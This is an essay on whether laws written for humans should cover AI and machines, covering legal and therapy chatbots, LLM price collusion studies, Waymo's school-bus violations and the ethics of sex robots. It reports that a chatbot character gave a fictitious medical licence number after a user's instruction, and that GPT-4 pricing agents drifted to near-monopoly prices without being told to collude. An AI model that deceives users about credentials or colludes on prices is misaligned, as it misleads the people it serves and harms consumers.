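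LegalZoom customers answered questions online and received finished documents. In *Janson v. LegalZoom.com* (2011), a federal court in Missouri reasoned that the company was providing a legal service, because a computer could not prepare a legal document unless a human had programmed it with legal principles chosen to suit the customer's answers. That was a sensible description of most legal software at the time, but it doesn't fit a language model well, since no programmer at OpenAI decided what a Missouri will should contain. A court could still hold the company responsible for offering the service, but it would need a different reason.

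On first reading, *Lola v. Skadden* (2015) suggests that legal licensing rules do not apply to chatbots. David Lola, a lawyer paid $25 an hour to review documents in North Carolina, claimed overtime pay, which federal rules deny to people practising law. He said he had only looked for set search terms, sorted documents into preset categories and sometimes blacked out text. The federal appeals court in New York let his claim proceed, reasoning that practising law requires at least some independent legal judgment and that, on his account, he had exercised none.

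The case is often cited to support the claim that a task a machine can perform entirely is not legal practice. The parties had agreed on this at the hearing, so the court did not have to test it. Taken literally, the claim would remove each task from the licensing law once a machine could do it. If a chatbot could draft a good contract, drafting contracts would no longer be legal practice, and anyone could do it for money. The court is better read as using "machine" to mean something without judgment, which was reasonable enough for document-sorting software in 2015. A chatbot that weighs a user's legal position and recommends a course of action is not a machine in that sense.

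A more direct test came in March 2026, when Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. The insurer, her opponent in the dispute, wants OpenAI to pay for the trouble her filings caused. Licensing laws exist chiefly to protect clients from bad advisers, so it is odd for a client's opponent to invoke one. But hopeless motions also burden courts and opponents, and a human lawyer who filed them would risk professional discipline.

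### What the bans on AI therapy forbid

Some legislatures have passed new laws rather than wait for courts to interpret old statutes. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. "Ban" describes these laws only loosely, as the differences between three of them show.

Illinois goes furthest towards forbidding AI therapy itself. Its 2025 law prohibits any individual, corporation or other entity from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with some conditions, for tasks such as keeping records. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law binds therapists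 as well as technology companies, so a licensed psychologist would break it by handing patients over to a chatbot.

Nevada's 2025 law prohibits companies that supply AI systems from claiming that a system can provide professional mental health care. They also may not supply a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as such care if a natural person provided it. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $15,000. Because the law uses this comparison with a natural person, its drafters did not have to decide whether software can practise therapy. The words "specifically programmed" create a large exception. A general-purpose chatbot that talks a user through a divorce every night may be doing what a therapist does, but its developer did not program it specifically for that.

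Tennessee's 2026 law bars developers and deployers from advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one. It treats a violation as a deceptive practice under consumer protection law. The law restricts only how companies describe a chatbot, so the chatbot can still offer comfort and coping exercises as long as they don't present it as a therapist. A company marketing a "wellness companion" would face much less legal risk in Tennessee than in Illinois.

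All three laws allow professionals to use AI as a tool. State regulators generally do not object to this use either, and concentrate instead on products sold as replacements for professionals, according to an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke summarised in PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

### Licensing the machine

Utah has allowed an AI system to replace doctors for one task. In a pilot announced in January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes some riskier kinds, such as opioid painkillers. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acted alone, and the company took out malpractice insurance to cover the system's decisions.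 Utah agreed to relax certain rules for the company for a limited period, under a state programme for trying out new technology, without making the system a doctor.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would allow an AI system to qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorised the system and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it. The bill has not become law.

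The argument for licensing chatbots is that a licence certifies competence, so barring a machine that can pass the same test as a doctor protects doctors' incomes more than patients' health. But a chatbot's competence needs to be checked for each task. White reports a study, co-written by the physician Jennifer Kraschnewski and published in May 2026, in which participating doctors judged common language models to have reached an accurate diagnosis about 76 per cent of the time. Kraschnewski said the error rate was more than double that of an average physician. On those figures, the models should not get a general licence to diagnose. However, such figures go out of date quickly, and they are of little use in deciding whether a system can safely renew a prescription for blood pressure tablets.

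Examining people also works partly because examiners know what other behaviour to expect from someone who passes. A person who can answer hard questions about drug interactions will almost certainly not give a fictitious licence number because a patient tells her to. Replika's character at first sensibly refused to give advice, but gave a fictitious licence number after one instruction. Testing it before that instruction would have told an examiner little about how it would behave afterwards. A licence for a machine would therefore have to specify the version of the model, the instructions it runs under and the acts it may perform, and would lapse when any of these changed. This is closer to the approval of a medical device than to a doctor's licence. The law firm Cooley (2026) likewise thinks the Pennsylvania complaint raises questions about oversight by the FDA as well as by licensing boards.

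A licence certifies competence, and it also identifies someone whom a board can discipline and a patient can sue. Athni (2026) notes that scholars dispute whether systems with no accountability and no fiduciary duty (the duty to put a patient's or client's interests first) should fill the same role as medical professionals. The threat of losing a career gives doctors a reason to be careful. Revoking a chatbot's licence would take it off the market, but no comparable threat works on the software itself.

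Licensing the company might work. States already license hospitals and pharmacies, and Utah's insurance requirement gives an injured patient someone to claim from. Fiduciary duty is harder to transfer to a company. Many states forbid ordinary companies to practise medicine, even through doctors they employ, for fear that the company's interest in profit will override the doctor's judgment. When the adviser is the company's own chatbot, there is no independent judgment to protect. A state that licensed chatbot companies would need another safeguard, such as a ban on recommending drugs for a fee.

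Supporters of access to advice reply that many people will never see the professional with whom chatbots are being compared. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. For a tenant facing eviction without a lawyer, a chatbot that is right most of the time may be a great improvement. This is a strong argument against a complete ban on legal chatbots, but it is weaker where a chatbot keeps people from help they could have had, as the Florida pastor says happened to him. It does not justify letting chatbots give false licence numbers, since a tenant can use the advice just as well without one.

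The remaining objection is free speech, which also bears mainly on the ban on practising. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a case about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, the US Supreme Court treated a counsellor's conversations with clients as speech, so a state cannot avoid the First Amendment simply by calling talk a treatment. Courts have not settled whether the same protection extends to a chatbot's output. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, describes a May 2025 order in a suit over a teenager's suicide. The federal judge accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The parties later settled, so the court never returned to the question.

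If courts recognize users' right to receive information, an outright ban on medical answers from chatbots will be hard to defend, because users may read the same answers in a book. A rule against claiming a licence is much easier to defend, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. The company could still argue that Emilie was fiction, but a court could address most of that argument by forbidding the characters to claim a real state's licence when a user asks for medical help.

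## Asking whether the harm depends on a human doing the act

The usual reason for extending a law from people to machines is harm. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The philosopher Joel Feinberg adapted this harm principle to criminal law in *Harm to Others* (1984). In his version, the fact that a criminal prohibition would probably prevent harm to people other than the offender is always a good reason for it, as long as no other method would work as well with fewer drawbacks. Feinberg used "harm" to mean a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery suffers a setback but is not harmed in this sense.

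Mill and Feinberg wanted to protect the freedom of the person the law restrains. Software has no freedom to lose, which makes restricting it easier to justify. But a ban on medical chatbots also restricts the freedom of the people who build and use them.

Feinberg's definition raises a different problem, because many philosophers doubt that a machine can wrong anyone. A falling rock, for example, injures a hiker without wronging him. But a company that releases a chatbot knowing it may recommend a fatal dose does wrong the patient who takes it. A legislator can therefore rely on the harm principle without deciding whether the chatbot itself can wrong anyone.

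A legislator can apply the principle to machines by listing the harms an existing law guards against and asking whether each one stays the same, shrinks or grows when a machine does the act. One law often guards against several harms. For example, the ban on practising medicine without a licence protects patients from bad advice and from impostors who want to examine them undressed. A chatbot can cause only the first of these harms.

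### Price fixing by a guy named Bob

Price fixing, in which competitors agree on what to charge, does the same harm no matter who arranges it. Customers pay the same extra money whether managers or their software fixed the price. Ohlhausen (2017) offered a simple way to check this in *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, a speech she gave as acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission.

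Ohlhausen described competitors who each give their confidential pricing plans to the same outside firm, whose algorithm then sets prices to suit the whole industry. She told her audience to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect the plans and tell every competitor what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. Lawyers already called Bob's arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and it is illegal even if the competitors never speak to each other.

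The substitution works because it changes only the actor, leaving the information, prices and customers the same. Ohlhausen also drew the opposite inference, that using an algorithm for something traditionally lawful is unlikely to create new liability. That inference is less safe, since the law may let Bob do something only because he does it poorly.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

In Ohlhausen's own example of lawful pricing, a small desert town in 1970 has three petrol stations, the only ones for 150 miles. Every Monday at six in the morning, one owner climbs a ladder and raises the price on his sign by five cents, and at ten he puts it back. If the other two eventually copy him and all three keep the higher price, drivers pay as much as they would to a cartel. But the owners haven't broken American antitrust law, because they never agreed to anything.

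Ohlhausen gave two reasons for tolerating this. A court has no sensible remedy, since it cannot order a seller to ignore prices that everyone can see. Such arrangements also tend to collapse unless there are few sellers, the product is identical, sales are small and frequent, and prices are public. Both reasons are about human sellers, and either could fail when software sets the prices.

Economists can state fairly exactly when a high price will last. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a week when both charge the high price and $6 a week when they compete. A seller who cuts the price alone earns $15 that week, but then the other responds and both earn $6 a week from then on. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of permanent punishment in its model. If a dollar due next week is worth δ dollars to the seller today, keeping the high price is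 worth 10/(1 − δ) and cutting it is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if δ is at least (15 − 10)/(15 − 6), or about 0.56.

Most businesses value a dollar received next week at far more than 56 cents, so the high price can last among human sellers too, but the theory does not predict that they will reach it. People misread each other's moves, lose patience or fail to notice a discount. Sellers using software that checks a rival's price every minute can punish a discount almost at once, so a seller gains very little by cutting the price.

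*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provided the first influential evidence that programs could reach high prices by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions of simulated competition, usually between two sellers. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. They typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the high price.

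This took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which made the result easy to dismiss. A shop that changed its prices hourly would need almost 23 years to complete 200,000 rounds.

Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 each set prices for one firm over 300 periods. Each copy saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not tell it that its competitor was a program. They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both sets led to prices above the competitive level. When the instructions merely repeated the profit goal, profits were close to a monopolist's, and prices were higher than when the instructions mentioned that undercutting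 a competitor increases sales.

Fish and colleagues also tested why this happened. They reset the simulation to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. When they replaced the notes with a plan to undercut, it charged less. An August 2026 update to the study reports that the main result also holds for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

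These sellers were unusually alike, and Keppo and colleagues found that differences between sellers weaken the effect. Two patient agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The rise fell to 10 per cent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data about its competitor's prices. With three patient agents the rise was 36 per cent, but it was only 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

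The way a firm sets up its model also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Most standard learning algorithms ended up charging little more than cost. Language models kept prices high when each chose a new price every period after seeing the full record of its competitor's prices. They moved towards competitive prices when they worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing plans only every 25 periods or so.

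Evidence from real markets is thinner. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and three other economists studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In places with two stations, profit margins did not change when one adopted it but rose 28 per cent when both did. In a later version, quoted by Harrington (2024), they still found that margins rose only if all the stations in such a small market adopted the software. The economists had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in pricing, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

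A legislator could reasonably conclude that price increases without an agreement are a greater danger where a few similar sellers use similar software. The case for a new law is much weaker where there are five or more sellers, or where sellers use very different software.

A remedy may also be easier to find than in the desert town. A court cannot order a petrol station owner to forget the sign across the road, but a regulator could order a firm to stop feeding its software the competitor's price history, and could test a copy of the software before and after the change. This would not always work. Bichler and colleagues found that when two differently configured models compete, one may keep its price high while the other repeatedly undercuts it slightly, and both prices can stay above cost. Regulating the instructions merchants give their software would be harder still, because a merchant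 could raise prices through innocent wording.

### What California and New York changed

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also forbids using one to coerce another business into adopting a recommended price. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, an algorithm is common if it has two or more users and draws on competitors' data.

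The law does not apply to the petrol station owner with the ladder, or to software that does the same thing faster. Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) cites a legislative staff analysis that found businesses using their own pricing software are unaffected. Two shops that use the same language model might be sharing a common algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to show conspiracy or coercion. For this reason, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* expresses doubt that the law prohibits much that was not already illegal in California.

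The bill's larger effect may be on lawsuits. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a plaintiff need only make a conspiracy plausible at the start of a case, without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. This helps when the evidence is inside a competitor's software. But a plaintiff who proves only that two programs monitored each other and raised their prices will still lose at trial.

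*AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, contrasts New York's law, which covers only residential rents, with California's, which covers algorithms in every market. New York's law forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that pools information from several landlords. It goes further than California's by removing the need to prove an agreement among the landlords, but it still applies only where they use such shared software. Neither state has forbidden separate programs from reaching high prices by tracking each other's prices.

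### Robot jockeys

Sometimes using a machine removes the harm. Camels run faster with a light rider, and for decades owners in the Gulf used small boys as jockeys. Traffickers brought many of them from countries such as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sudan. The boys fell and suffered serious injuries, and some trainers underfed them to keep them light.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates outlawed child camel jockeys in 2005. Racing continued because owners replaced the boys with small robots. An owner drives alongside the track and works the robot's whip by remote control.

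A legislator who extended the ban to "any rider under eighteen, human or machine" would outlaw every robot built since 2005 without protecting anyone. Riding harmed the human rider, so using a machine instead removed the harm. The same reasoning applies to laws that keep children out of mines, or to a Sunday law meant only to give workers a rest.

Even in the simple case of camel racing, replacing a human jockey with a robot removes the harm to the jockey but not to the camel. A whip hurts just as much when a motor swings it, so a rule against beating animals should apply to the owner who operates the robot.

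### Which traffic rules still make sense

Some traffic laws guard against the failings of human drivers, while others protect people from vehicles no matter who or what is driving. Bans on drunk driving and holding a phone make no sense for software. New York requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, which a driverless car cannot do and does not need to.

Pedestrians rely on red lights to cross safely, and any vehicle that runs one puts them in danger. A rule to stop for a school bus protects children who may run into the road, and a rule to make way for an ambulance protects the patient inside. These rules should bind a driverless car at least as strictly as a human driver.

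Other rules address both human limitations and harms that are the same whoever acts. Speed limits allow for the time a human takes to notice a hazard and brake, so software with faster reactions might safely drive a little faster. But a car that hits a pedestrian at 50 miles an hour does the same damage whether a human or software is driving, and other road users need to predict its speed when they pull out. A legislator might therefore reduce the minimum gap between two driverless lorries long before raising the speed limit outside a school.

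The answer can also depend on what the person in the car is supposed to do. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi can be drunk, because he has no control over the car. But if the person in the front seat may have to take over, that person needs to be sober even while the software is driving.

### Who is the driver?

Most traffic offences are acts by a driver, so a rule that should bind a driverless car may fail because police have nobody to charge. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because their forms required a driver. The Miami Herald quotes a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles saying that new regulations were meant to close this gap.

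Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to send the notice to the department, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving posed a clear danger. A manufacturer that fails to do so may lose its permit.

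The notice mainly gives the department evidence for wider restrictions, and does not itself impose a fine. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), these restrictions can include limits on a company's fleet size, operating area, speed and the weather its cars may drive in. They suit a company better than points on a licence because they change what all its cars do.

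Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's responsibilities between the company behind an authorised self-driving car and the person in the driving seat. The company is responsible for how the car drives itself. The person, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for what the car does while driving itself, but must be fit to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. The government must also set safety principles requiring these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

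### Waymo and the school buses

To protect children, Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras recorded 19 violations by driverless taxis from Waymo, which Alphabet owns, between 19 August and 14 November 2025. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The city sends tickets to a vehicle's registered owner, so Waymo received them.

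Waymo explained that it had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, describes how a software release in August 2025 changed the way the cars predicted what others would do. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and drive it on to clear the road. A human driver knows that keeping out of a bus's way matters less than the safety of the children getting off it, and no legislator would think to write that down.

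The same software release went to the whole fleet, so the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It fixed the software in every car between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled it in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, and that it refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

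The violations continued, and the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November the federal regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether Waymo's correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete.

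One of these later incidents was partly a human's mistake. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the stopped bus.

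Those other vehicles give some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. But other motorists' violations do not excuse a driver who passes a school bus. The comparison is more relevant to whether the fleet should be on the road at all. The useful figure for that question is how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus when they encounter one, which a raw count of 24 does not provide.

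### Equal treatment of people and machines

In *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott, a law professor, proposes a general principle of AI legal neutrality, under which the law should not discriminate between human and AI behaviour. Abbott argues that unequal rules lead people to choose the worse way of doing a job. For example, a business may replace a cashier with a slightly more expensive machine to avoid payroll tax, and a law that requires a human driver may keep a safer self-driving car off the road.

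Abbott thinks that machines morally deserve no rights, and that the law should treat machine and human behaviour equally because people would benefit. He offers this neutrality only as a default, which legislators may depart from for good reasons such as transparency and accountability.

As a default, the principle helps identify rules that survive only from habit. A legislator who wants to stop software from renewing prescriptions should have to identify a harm that is worse when software renews them. The principle also weighs against exemptions for machines, since a company cannot excuse a car that runs a red light on the grounds that nobody was driving.

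Equal treatment is harder to define when one piece of software drives thousands of cars. A person who passed 24 school buses in five months would almost certainly lose his licence. Most Waymo cars have clean records if each counts as a separate driver. Counted as one driver, the software has a terrible record, but it has also driven much further than any person could. Neither way of counting is obviously neutral, and the two support opposite decisions about Waymo's permit.

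The best reason to treat driving software more strictly than learner drivers before it goes on the road is that the same software is copied into many cars. If a regulator approves a bad release, thousands of cars will have the same fault and tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas an examiner who passes a bad learner puts only one more bad driver on the road. California requires a manufacturer of ordinary-sized driverless cars to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase before it can apply to move on. This stricter treatment is justified even though learner drivers face no similar requirement.

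Because software can be copied, a company can also correct many cars at once. Waymo changed the software in more than 3,000 cars within two weeks, and no government could retrain 3,000 motorists that quickly. That speed is a reason to give a company a short deadline for fixing a fault and to restrict its fleet if the fix fails. Punishing a person for a single mistake makes sense partly because nobody can correct his behavior directly.

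Speed justifies a different exception. The law tolerates sellers who follow each other's prices partly because people find this hard to keep up, and software may make it easy. A legislator could write a stricter rule for software, or forbid the harmful method for all sellers. California's definition of a common pricing algorithm takes the second approach. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes it as covering "any methodology, including a computer, software, or other technology", which might include a person with a notebook.

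Scale alone can turn a nuisance into a serious harm. In the United States, a person may generally call a stranger to sell something unless the stranger has asked not to receive such calls. Since 1991, federal law has restricted calls that use an artificial or recorded voice much more tightly, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that this includes AI-generated voices. A single call of either kind is equally annoying, but a human caller gets tired and expects to be paid, which limits the number of calls. A machine can call thousands of people in an afternoon at almost no cost.

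Many laws rely on the limits of human time without mentioning them. Legislators did not need to cap how many complaints a person could send to a council or how many public records requests they could make, because writing them took time. An AI agent removes that limit, even though each complaint or request it sends would be legal if a person sent it. A cap on the total is usually better than a ban on machines, since it also stops a company from hiring a thousand people to do the same thing and still lets someone use an agent to write one complaint.

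Abbott's principle would eventually hold human drivers to a stricter standard. In BRINK's interview *Should AI be Treated the Same as Humans Legally?*, he points out that courts usually judge a driver who causes an accident by what a reasonable person would have done, while a manufacturer may be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. He thinks this difference discourages the use of safer machines. He suggests that once driverless cars are normal, a person who chooses to drive should be liable for any accident that a driverless car would have avoided.

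Making human drivers pay for damage that a computer would have avoided is defensible, because the injured person did not choose to have a slower driver on the road. The same rule would be a poor basis for imprisonment, because a driver who brakes as quickly as any human can has done nothing blameworthy.

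## Asking whether the act is wrong for what it expresses

A person can break a law against mutilating corpses without injuring anyone, so a legislator cannot decide by counting injuries whether that law should cover a machine. The legislator might be able to decide by using the symbolic justification for the law, but would need to explain how an act can convey contempt.

### How an act can express contempt

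Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law*, define expression as the way an action or statement manifests a state of mind. On their account, whether an act is right depends on the attitude it shows towards people. A man who stays away from his mother's hospital bed to avoid infecting her does nothing wrong, but if he stays away because he finds hospitals unpleasant, he treats her callously.

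A person suffers expressive harm when others treat her on principles that show an inappropriate attitude towards her. If a woman's neighbours casually throw beer bottles onto her lawn, having to pick up the litter is an ordinary harm, and their disregard for her is an expressive one. If a storm had blown the same bottles out of their bin and onto her lawn, she would suffer only the ordinary harm.

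An act can express something that the actor did not intend and most people do not see, provided the community could recognise it by examining its own practices closely enough. Anderson and Pildes describe a white hotel guest who hands his car keys to a black man in a business suit, assuming he is the valet. The guest insults the man without intending to. Male managers used to compliment female colleagues on their looks as a matter of course. On this theory, the habit was insulting before most people saw it that way, since men did not treat each other like that at work. The theory leaves a lot of room for disagreement, because a critic can always argue that the majority has not looked closely enough.

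If software has no attitudes, a machine acting alone can no more hold anyone in contempt than a storm can. But people choose to build and run machines, and those choices can express attitudes. An undertaker who bought a machine to break up bodies for cheaper disposal would show disregard for the dead. Anderson and Pildes also accept that something can express a feeling that nobody has, as when a cheerful musician plays a sad tune. A chatbot's racist joke can therefore express contempt even if everyone at the company finds it appalling. The joke is less clearly an expressive harm, because a company that tried hard to prevent it has not acted on a principle of contempt for anyone.

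Using a machine can also make an act more insulting. An officer who tells parents that their son has died in combat shows them respect by coming in person. An army that left the job to a chatbot would show them less, even if the chatbot used the same words. The symbolic justification can therefore support a stricter rule for machines than for people, even when the harm is no greater.

It is harder to say what a state expresses by leaving something alone. A state with no law against adultery does not recommend adultery. Inaction expresses more when the public has asked the government to stop something and the government lets it go ahead. In 2018, Houston had to choose whether to act on such a request.

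### The doll business in Houston

KinkySdollS, a Canadian company, wanted to open a business in Houston where customers could use its humanlike dolls before deciding whether to buy them. *No sex with robots! Houston bans anthropomorphic prostitutes* (Lozano, 2018) reports that the company said the dolls could speak and felt warm to the touch, and that some cost more than $3,000. The business would have been the first of its kind in the United States, and the press called it a robot brothel.

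Texas prostitution law did not cover the company's business. Zorkin, in *Why the Fight Over Sex Robot Brothels Won’t be About “Prostitution”*, points out that the offence requires a person who offers or agrees to engage in sexual conduct for a fee, and a doll is not a person. A prosecutor might have tried charging the company, as prosecutors charged the laundry owners under the Sunday laws, but the company was renting out an object, not offering to engage in sexual conduct itself.

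On 3 October 2018 the city council unanimously amended its ordinance on adult arcades, which had defined an "arcade device" as a machine that shows entertainment to five or fewer people for payment. The new definition adds any "anthropomorphic device or object" used for entertainment with at least one person. A new clause also bars owners, operators and employees from knowingly allowing sexual acts on the premises, with or without such a device. The company could still run a showroom and sell dolls for use at home.

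People gave very different reasons for wanting the business stopped. Elijah Rising, a Christian group that campaigns against sex trafficking, collected more than 13,000 signatures. Its spokesman said the business would be "an entry point for men who might be interested in purchasing sex", according to Houston Public Media's *Robot-Brothel Debate Has Houstonians Questioning The Morality, Future Of Sex With Devices*. This is an indirect-duty reason because the wrong would be done later, to somebody else. The reason depends on evidence about how people behave.

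Council member Brenda Stardig did not want Houston "to be known worldwide for these things". She may have feared losing visitors or investment, which would be a harm. But the city's reputation would suffer only because of what outsiders took its permission to mean, so her reason is mainly symbolic. A resident quoted the passage in Ephesians about a man leaving his parents to join his wife, and observed that it does not mention joining a robot. He seems to have thought the act wrong in itself, whatever it expressed or led to, and none of the three justifications covers that view. Council member Greg Travis called the proposal "weird" and "gross", which describes a reaction without giving a reason for it. Neither Lozano nor Houston Public Media quotes anyone who claimed the dolls would injure a customer.

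Tamler Sommers, a philosopher at the University of Houston, told Houston Public Media that people were worried about how it would reflect on their city to have the first such business. He thought this, rather than trafficking, was the real concern. People do not seem to have objected to machines replacing humans in general. Gamotis, writing for a law journal at the University of Richmond, notes that self-driving floor scrubbers at Walmart and robot waiters in a sushi restaurant had provoked no comparable outcry.

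The limits of the ordinance support Sommers's diagnosis. The council banned the business of renting out dolls but left sales alone. If using a doll leads men to pay for sex with women, a doll at home should do so at least as surely as a rented one, since the owner can use it every day. A council concerned with what the city visibly permits, however, would ban the business and ignore use at home.

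A more mundane explanation is that the council could not have gone further without legal risk. *Legal resistance to sex robots* describes a 2008 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down Texas's ban on selling sex toys. A Texas city that banned the sale of dolls would have invited the same challenge.

Houston officials said they were not trying to legislate morality. Anderson and Pildes would not treat that as decisive, since a council has no more control over the meaning of its acts than the hotel guest does. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has questioned whether a body like a council can have attitudes, because its members may vote the same way for different reasons. Anderson and Pildes reply that judges already attribute purposes to legislatures whenever they interpret a statute by its purpose, and that attributing an attitude requires nothing more. This reply only partly works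 for Houston. The council plainly meant to keep the business out, but the attitude behind that purpose could have been respect for women, for scripture or for the city's image.

### When a robot takes the place of a victim

The Houston doll would have replaced the person selling sex, but philosophers have written more about robots that replace a victim. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, imagines a robot that looks like a real woman, refuses sex, and struggles if the user continues. Because the robot feels nothing, the user has not raped anyone. *Is Sex With Robots Rape?* likewise attributes the moral difference between the robot and a human being to the robot's lack of moral status.

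Sparrow argues that the act still represents the rape of a woman. He thinks designing a robot for this purpose is wrong because it may make real rapes more likely, expresses disrespect for women and encourages a vice in the user. He finds the first reason convincing but accepts that it won't persuade many people, because the evidence about pornography and video games is disputed. The other two reasons do not depend on that evidence.

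One objection is that sex with a robot represents only sex with a robot, since a robot cannot be raped. Sparrow answers that nobody would program a robot to refuse unless its refusal represented a woman's refusal. Another objection is that some users desire robots as robots and are not thinking of women. He replies that the community determines what an act represents, so a few people with unusual desires cannot change its meaning by themselves.

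Sparrow considers two ways to find out what the community thinks: asking what most people would conclude, or asking what a well-informed representative member would conclude. The answers can differ. If a robot neither agrees nor refuses, a well-informed member who defines rape as sex without consent may see a representation of rape, but Sparrow suspects that most people in Australia, North America and Britain would not. A criminal court could hardly rely on the well-informed member's view, because defendants would have to guess what this imaginary person thinks.

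Some critics reply that fiction belongs inside a "magic circle", where ordinary moral judgment does not apply. A novelist can describe a murder without approving of it. Sparrow has some sympathy with this view, but points out that people do condemn racist representations. He also argues that what someone enjoys over a long period is part of his character, even if he never acts on it. This is plausible, but Sparrow acknowledges an awkward consequence. If pretended cruelty to a robot makes someone vicious, one might expect pretended kindness to make him virtuous, yet patting a robot dog does not make anyone kind.

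While Sparrow mainly asks what engineers should build, Danaher asks in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* what the criminal law should forbid. His tentative argument has two premises: that the criminal law may regulate some wrongful conduct even if it harms nobody else, and that using robots to act out rape or child sexual abuse is wrongful conduct of this kind. To set aside harm to others, he assumes at first that using the robot does not affect how the user treats real people.

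Danaher supports the first premise with arguments from two philosophers, but doesn't defend them. Steven Wall argues that if the law may protect people's well-being, it may also protect their moral character, because living well depends partly on character. Antony Duff argues that the law may condemn "public wrongs", which call for a response from the whole community, and gives hate speech as an example. Followers of Mill and Feinberg would reject the premise, and Danaher admits he has a lot of sympathy with them.

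The second premise relies on Stephanie Patridge's idea of an "incorrigible social meaning", a meaning that nobody can reasonably deny. One of her examples is *Custer's Revenge*, a 1982 video game that rewarded players for raping a Native American woman. Patridge argues that someone who enjoys the game either wants the real thing or is insensitive to the history behind it. Danaher thinks this inference is stronger with a robot, because the user acts with his own body instead of through a character on a screen.

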